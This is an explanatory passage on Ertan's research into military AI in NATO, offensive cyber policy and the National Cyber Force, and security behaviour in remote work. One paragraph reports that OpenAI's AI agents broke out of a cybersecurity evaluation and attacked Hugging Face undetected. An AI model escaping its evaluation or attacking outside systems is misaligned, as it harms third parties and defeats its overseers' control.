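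The report's four categories suggest that some military uses of AI need stricter testing than others. If maintenance software makes a wrong prediction, a helicopter may sit in a hangar for a week, but a wrong identification by an air defence system can kill a friendly pilot. Armed forces could adopt the maintenance software quickly and test anything that selects targets much more strictly. The claim that any failure could be catastrophic obscures this difference. Data analytics would be hard to classify, since a program that only sorts images may end up suggesting whom to attack.

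### Later use and changes since 2021

Other researchers have used the country data. *The Impact of AI on NATO Member States* uses them, along with a comparison of the American and French defence strategies, to study how AI might affect the members' strategic thinking. This is a good use of the data because no single government document covers so many countries. Anyone who reuses the figures should first check them against the appendix, and should not treat the list of systems as a measure of second-wave AI.

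Much of what the report described has since changed. NATO now has 32 members, according to Fallon's *The 2024 NATO Summit*. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, and both already belonged to the American-led AI partnership. The report counted two military AI strategies, but Britain released its own in June 2022, about six months after the report's publication, and Canada's defence department followed in 2024.

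NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that generative AI, which produces text and images, had become a top priority, though the official summary gave few details. According to Aletihad, the other priorities include putting the six principles into practice, making allies' AI systems interoperable, and working more closely with industry and universities. Gray and Ertan had identified interoperability as a problem three years earlier.

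Members have also pursued norms outside the alliance. In February 2023, the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy on the last day of an international summit on the subject. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) explains that the United States wanted to define irresponsible behaviour in more detail than the summit's declaration did.

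Deployment has changed the most. In 2021, Gray and Ertan described Project Maven as a program for analysing drone footage in the fight against Islamic State. Its successor is software for targeting, which the United States has used in a major war. In 2025, NATO bought a version for its own operational command from the American company Palantir. Gray and Ertan had expected NATO to convene its members and write standards, not to supply them with a common AI system. The purchase may improve interoperability faster than a standard could, but it also makes the allies more dependent on an American supplier, which France wanted to avoid.

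## Writing on cyber operations, cyber strategy and workplace security

Besides military AI, Ertan wrote about how states attack each other's networks and about the everyday habits that make a network easier or harder to break into. Most of this writing dates from 2020 and 2021. She co-wrote nearly all of it, so her own opinions are harder to identify than in her thesis.

### AI in cyber attack and defence

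On 17 March 2021, Ed Stacey interviewed Ertan for *Strife*, a blog based at King's College London, as the third part of a series on offensive cyber operations. According to Royal Holloway's record of the interview, they discussed how attackers were using AI at the time, how that might change, whether AI would shift the balance between attack and defence, and arms racing. The record does not include her answers.

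A few months earlier, in the introduction to *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030*, Ertan, Floyd and colleagues (2020) cited a warning by Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, that AI would make cyber threats more "pernicious" and might alter the nature of warfare. This is only a small clue to Ertan's own views, because four editors signed the introduction and they do not discuss what AI might do for defenders.

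Software that finds a flaw in a program can help an attacker break in or help the program's maker repair it, so it is hard to say which side benefits. That depends on who finds the flaw first, how quickly the repair reaches users, and how much a mistake would harm each side.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Some of the arguments for attackers concern organisations more than technology, such as defenders' greater bureaucracy and their need for reliable systems. A hospital has to check that a repair won't disable equipment its patients depend on, while an attacker whose program crashes can usually try again. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers how AI at various levels of ability might strengthen or weaken arguments of this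 kind. That seems more useful than a single verdict, since AI could find flaws in minutes while repairs still wait for approval from a committee that meets once a month.

According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), the weaknesses of AI systems favour attackers, who lose less when a system fails, especially if they don't mind collateral damage. If a bank's defensive software wrongly shuts down its payments, the bank suffers the same disruption an attack could cause. The same report warns defenders against automating so much that they lose human expertise, which is close to Ertan's concern about automation bias in armies.

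In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators did not know about the attack while it was happening. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* opens with this incident but argues that attackers will gain only in the short term. It predicts a long-term advantage for defenders and argues that detection increasingly favours them.

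The break-in showed that AI agents can attack a real company without anyone telling them to, which was speculative when Ertan gave her interview. It is much weaker evidence about the overall balance between attackers and defenders, because a successful attack makes the news and nobody outside the defending companies knows how many others failed.

### *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030*

In June 2020, Stoltenberg launched NATO 2030, an initiative asking for ideas for strengthening the alliance over the next decade. The CCDCOE, King's College London and the American university William & Mary responded with a book on cyber threats, which Ertan edited with Kathryn Floyd, Piret Pernik and Tim Stevens. David van Weel, NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, gave the keynote at the book's online launch in January 2021, according to ERR News' *NATO Cyber defense center launches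 cyber threats 2030 overview*.

Ertan co-edited the book but co-wrote only its introduction. She and the other editors describe dependence on digital networks as a systemic weakness that criminals and hostile states can exploit. They want NATO's leaders to better understand adversaries' intentions and capabilities, and they ask for threat intelligence that politicians can follow and act on. At least two outside experts anonymously reviewed each of the thirteen chapters.

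The chapters cover Russia, new technologies, warfare, intelligence sharing, and regulation. In the first, the Finnish officer Juha Kukkola argues that Russia could gain a lasting advantage by building a national section of the internet that it can disconnect from the rest of the world. With fewer outside connections, an enemy would have fewer ways in, and the Russian state could watch and control the whole network from the centre. Its own hackers could still attack countries that had left their networks open. Kukkola calls this "structural cyber asymmetry".

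The plan's original deadline was 2024, but Kukkola notes that President Putin had apparently agreed to postpone it until at least 2030. In the next chapter, Joe Cheravitch and Bilyana Lilly discuss Russia's difficulty in recruiting and paying for cyber specialists, which matters to the plan because a closed network would still need skilled people to run it.

Martin Libicki and Olesya Tkacheva examine how a cyber conflict might escalate. A state could respond to an attack with a more damaging one in cyberspace, which they call vertical escalation, or it could escalate horizontally by responding in another domain, such as the sea or the air. Simona Soare and Joe Burton imagine a concerted cyberattack on a "smart city", where so many services depend on connected devices that a local failure becomes a problem for the alliance. Andreas Haggman, who also took his doctorate at Royal Holloway, recommends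 wargames for thinking through such futures. Ertan was familiar with this kind of work because she had designed crisis scenarios in industry.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the foreword. He observes that cyberspace is largely civilian and commercial, and that governments do not drive many of the main changes in it. He wants the next generation of technology to be secure from the start, and thinks the West should neither "lock down" nor "weaponise" cyberspace. He also wrote the foreword to Ertan's next large joint project, about a British organisation set up to carry out cyberattacks.

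### The Offensive Cyber Working Group and the National Cyber Force

Ertan helped to lead the Offensive Cyber Working Group, which studies British offensive cyber operations and the policies behind them. Her co-director in 2021 was Andrew Dwyer, then a researcher at Durham University. Dwyer has since moved to Royal Holloway, and his RUSI profile lists him as the group's lead.

In 2020 and 2021, the group and researchers from King's College London studied the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations. Devanny, Dwyer, Ertan and Stevens (2021) published the results in *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* They signed the whole report jointly, so its argument is not Ertan's alone.

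Britain created the force in 2020. It combines staff from GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and the Ministry of Defence with specialists from MI6 and the government's defence laboratory. Ministers wanted it to grow to 3,000 people by 2030, half the size of US Cyber Command in 2021, and gave it a very wide remit covering hostile states, terrorists and organised criminals.

Devanny and his co-authors argue that the force cannot do all of this equally well and that ministers will have to choose. They put the security of Britain's own networks first and give offensive operations "an important but subordinate place" in national strategy. They recommend that the force spend most of its effort on supporting military operations and on persistent, low-level operations against the systems that hostile states and criminal groups use for their attacks. Taking down a ransomware gang's servers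 would be one such low-level operation. They advise against making an adversary's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply, the main target.

They consider it almost impossible to deter or coerce another state by cyber means alone, so a threat to its power grid may achieve little. They also object on ethical grounds, because such a threat puts civilians at risk, and they point out that a legal operation is not always the ethical choice. A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, and Britain would weaken its own case for such norms if it prepared to do so.

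The 2021 report is more cautious than Ertan's student team was in 2018, when the team proposed a retaliatory cyberattack on the country behind a fictional crisis. The report doesn't rule out retaliation, but says it is easiest to justify against the attacker's own operational infrastructure.

Much of the report is about who would be in charge. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence had a history of disputes over authority, and either the Foreign Secretary or the Defence Secretary might have to approve an operation, depending on its type. The report called for a senior minister to lead on cyber strategy and a deputy national security adviser to work solely on it. It also raised the concern that experienced staff settled near Cheltenham or Corsham might not want to move to the new headquarters the government planned in the north of England.

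Ertan and her co-authors also call for continuous checks on whether the force is effective, with oversight from Parliament's intelligence committee. This may be the hardest of their recommendations to carry out, and they don't propose a measure of success. If a criminal gang loses its servers and returns a month later with new ones, the operation might count as a failure or as a month of prevented attacks. Outsiders could not easily judge because the details are secret, and the paper itself had to rely largely on public statements and press reports.

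Martin complained in his foreword that offensive cyber had received "far too little public attention". It is discussed more now. RUSI's *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026) is a volume on the subject, and Dwyer co-wrote its conclusion with two others. The National Cyber Force funded that volume, whereas a public research council funded the 2021 project, so the earlier report was more independent of its subject.

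### People and security at work

Ertan and Georgia Crossland joined Royal Holloway's doctoral centre in the same year. They worked together on security behaviour in organisations before the pandemic, which became a new case for them to study. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of research on the subject, groups everyday behaviour under four headings: following security policy, coordination between groups, handling email and phishing, and choosing passwords. It treats an organisation's security culture as a theme common to all four.

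When offices closed in March 2020, many employees began connecting to their employers' networks from home, often on their own devices. In *Remote working and Cyber Security*, Crossland and Ertan (2021) explain how strict security rules can backfire in these conditions. If a company bans online collaboration tools because files might leak through them, employees who need the tools for their jobs may use them anyway, perhaps on a personal laptop. This "shadow IT" can leave the company less secure than before, because its security staff cannot protect against weaknesses they don't know about. Working from home also creates risks that software cannot remove. Crossland and Ertan give the example of lawyers from competing firms who share a house and can overhear each other's calls.

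The pair then carried out their own study with the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Centre, which funded it. *Remote Working and Cyber Security*, which reports the literature review done before the interviews, describes the aim as understanding the "psychological contract" between employees and leaders from the perspective of cyber risk. The term means the unwritten expectations each side has of the other. Earlier research had linked remote working to changes in loyalty and in how far people followed company policy, but it mostly concerned employees who had chosen to work from home and saw it as a perk.

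Between January and April 2021, Ertan and Crossland interviewed 18 senior security professionals from a range of sectors, all of them chief information security officers or managers in similar posts. The interviews followed agreed themes but left room for people to raise their own. The researchers then anonymised the transcripts and coded them together, marking passages by topic to see which ideas recurred. Ertan (2021), in *New Publication*, summarises what they found:

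- Employers reacted in opposite ways. Some relaxed their rules on devices and trusted staff to get the job done, while others tightened restrictions, occasionally at a cost to productivity.
- Security managers worried more about insider threats, meaning harm that employees cause deliberately or by accident, because they could see less of what people were doing.
- Flexible hours and online social events were the most common forms of support, but no single approach suited everyone.
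- Interviewees described a better security culture where leaders explained their approach clearly and applied it consistently.

Ertan and Crossland recommend that managers explain what each security control is for and consider employees' needs when writing the rules. This is a sensible response to shadow IT, since people are less likely to evade a rule if they understand it and can still do their work. However, the study doesn't test whether these measures work.

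Ertan acknowledges the small sample and does not generalise from it. The study is also limited because every interviewee was a manager. Their account of how employees felt is second-hand, and their worry about insider threats is not evidence that insiders caused more breaches. In a conference talk on the study, *Remote working and (in)security*, Ertan suggested that later research should include junior staff, whose opinions often go unheard.

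In both this study and her military research, she relied on expert interviews and looked at how organisations behave when they adopt technology in a hurry. A company that sends its staff home with unfamiliar software faces some of the same difficulties as an army that buys an AI system its officers don't understand. In both cases, the people in charge may not know how others use the technology. But the stakes are very different, and soldiers have less freedom than office workers to ignore a tool they dislike.

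### Publications since joining NATO

In the 2023 article, Ertan mentions her publications on the war in Ukraine and on lethal autonomous weapons, but the article gives no titles or conclusions, so it shows only which topics she worked on. She held a fellowship with the Hague programme and, before joining NATO, also spoke at a Hague conference on cyber norms.

NATO's own cyber policy changed over the same period. At the Warsaw summit in 2016, the alliance recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations, alongside land, sea and air, and its members pledged to improve their cyber defences. At the Vilnius summit in July 2023, they endorsed a new cyber defence concept. According to the communiqué, the concept brings the political, military and technical levels of NATO's cyber defence closer together in peacetime, crisis and war, and involves private companies where appropriate.

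Such a policy is "proactive" in that allies start working together before a crisis. The word can also describe a more aggressive approach, such as the American doctrine of "persistent engagement", under which US Cyber Command constantly contests its adversaries' activity, including outside American networks. Devanny and colleagues noted in 2021 that this doctrine was hard to reconcile with France's clear distinction between offensive and defensive operations and with Germany's constitutional restrictions on military cyber operations.

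NATO accommodates these differences by leaving offensive capabilities under national control. When an alliance operation needs a cyberattack, members can volunteer to provide one under an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies. Britain was the first to offer. The persistent operations that Ertan and her co-authors recommended in 2021, before she joined NATO's staff, were therefore a proposal for one country's force. The 2023 concept does not commit the alliance to them.
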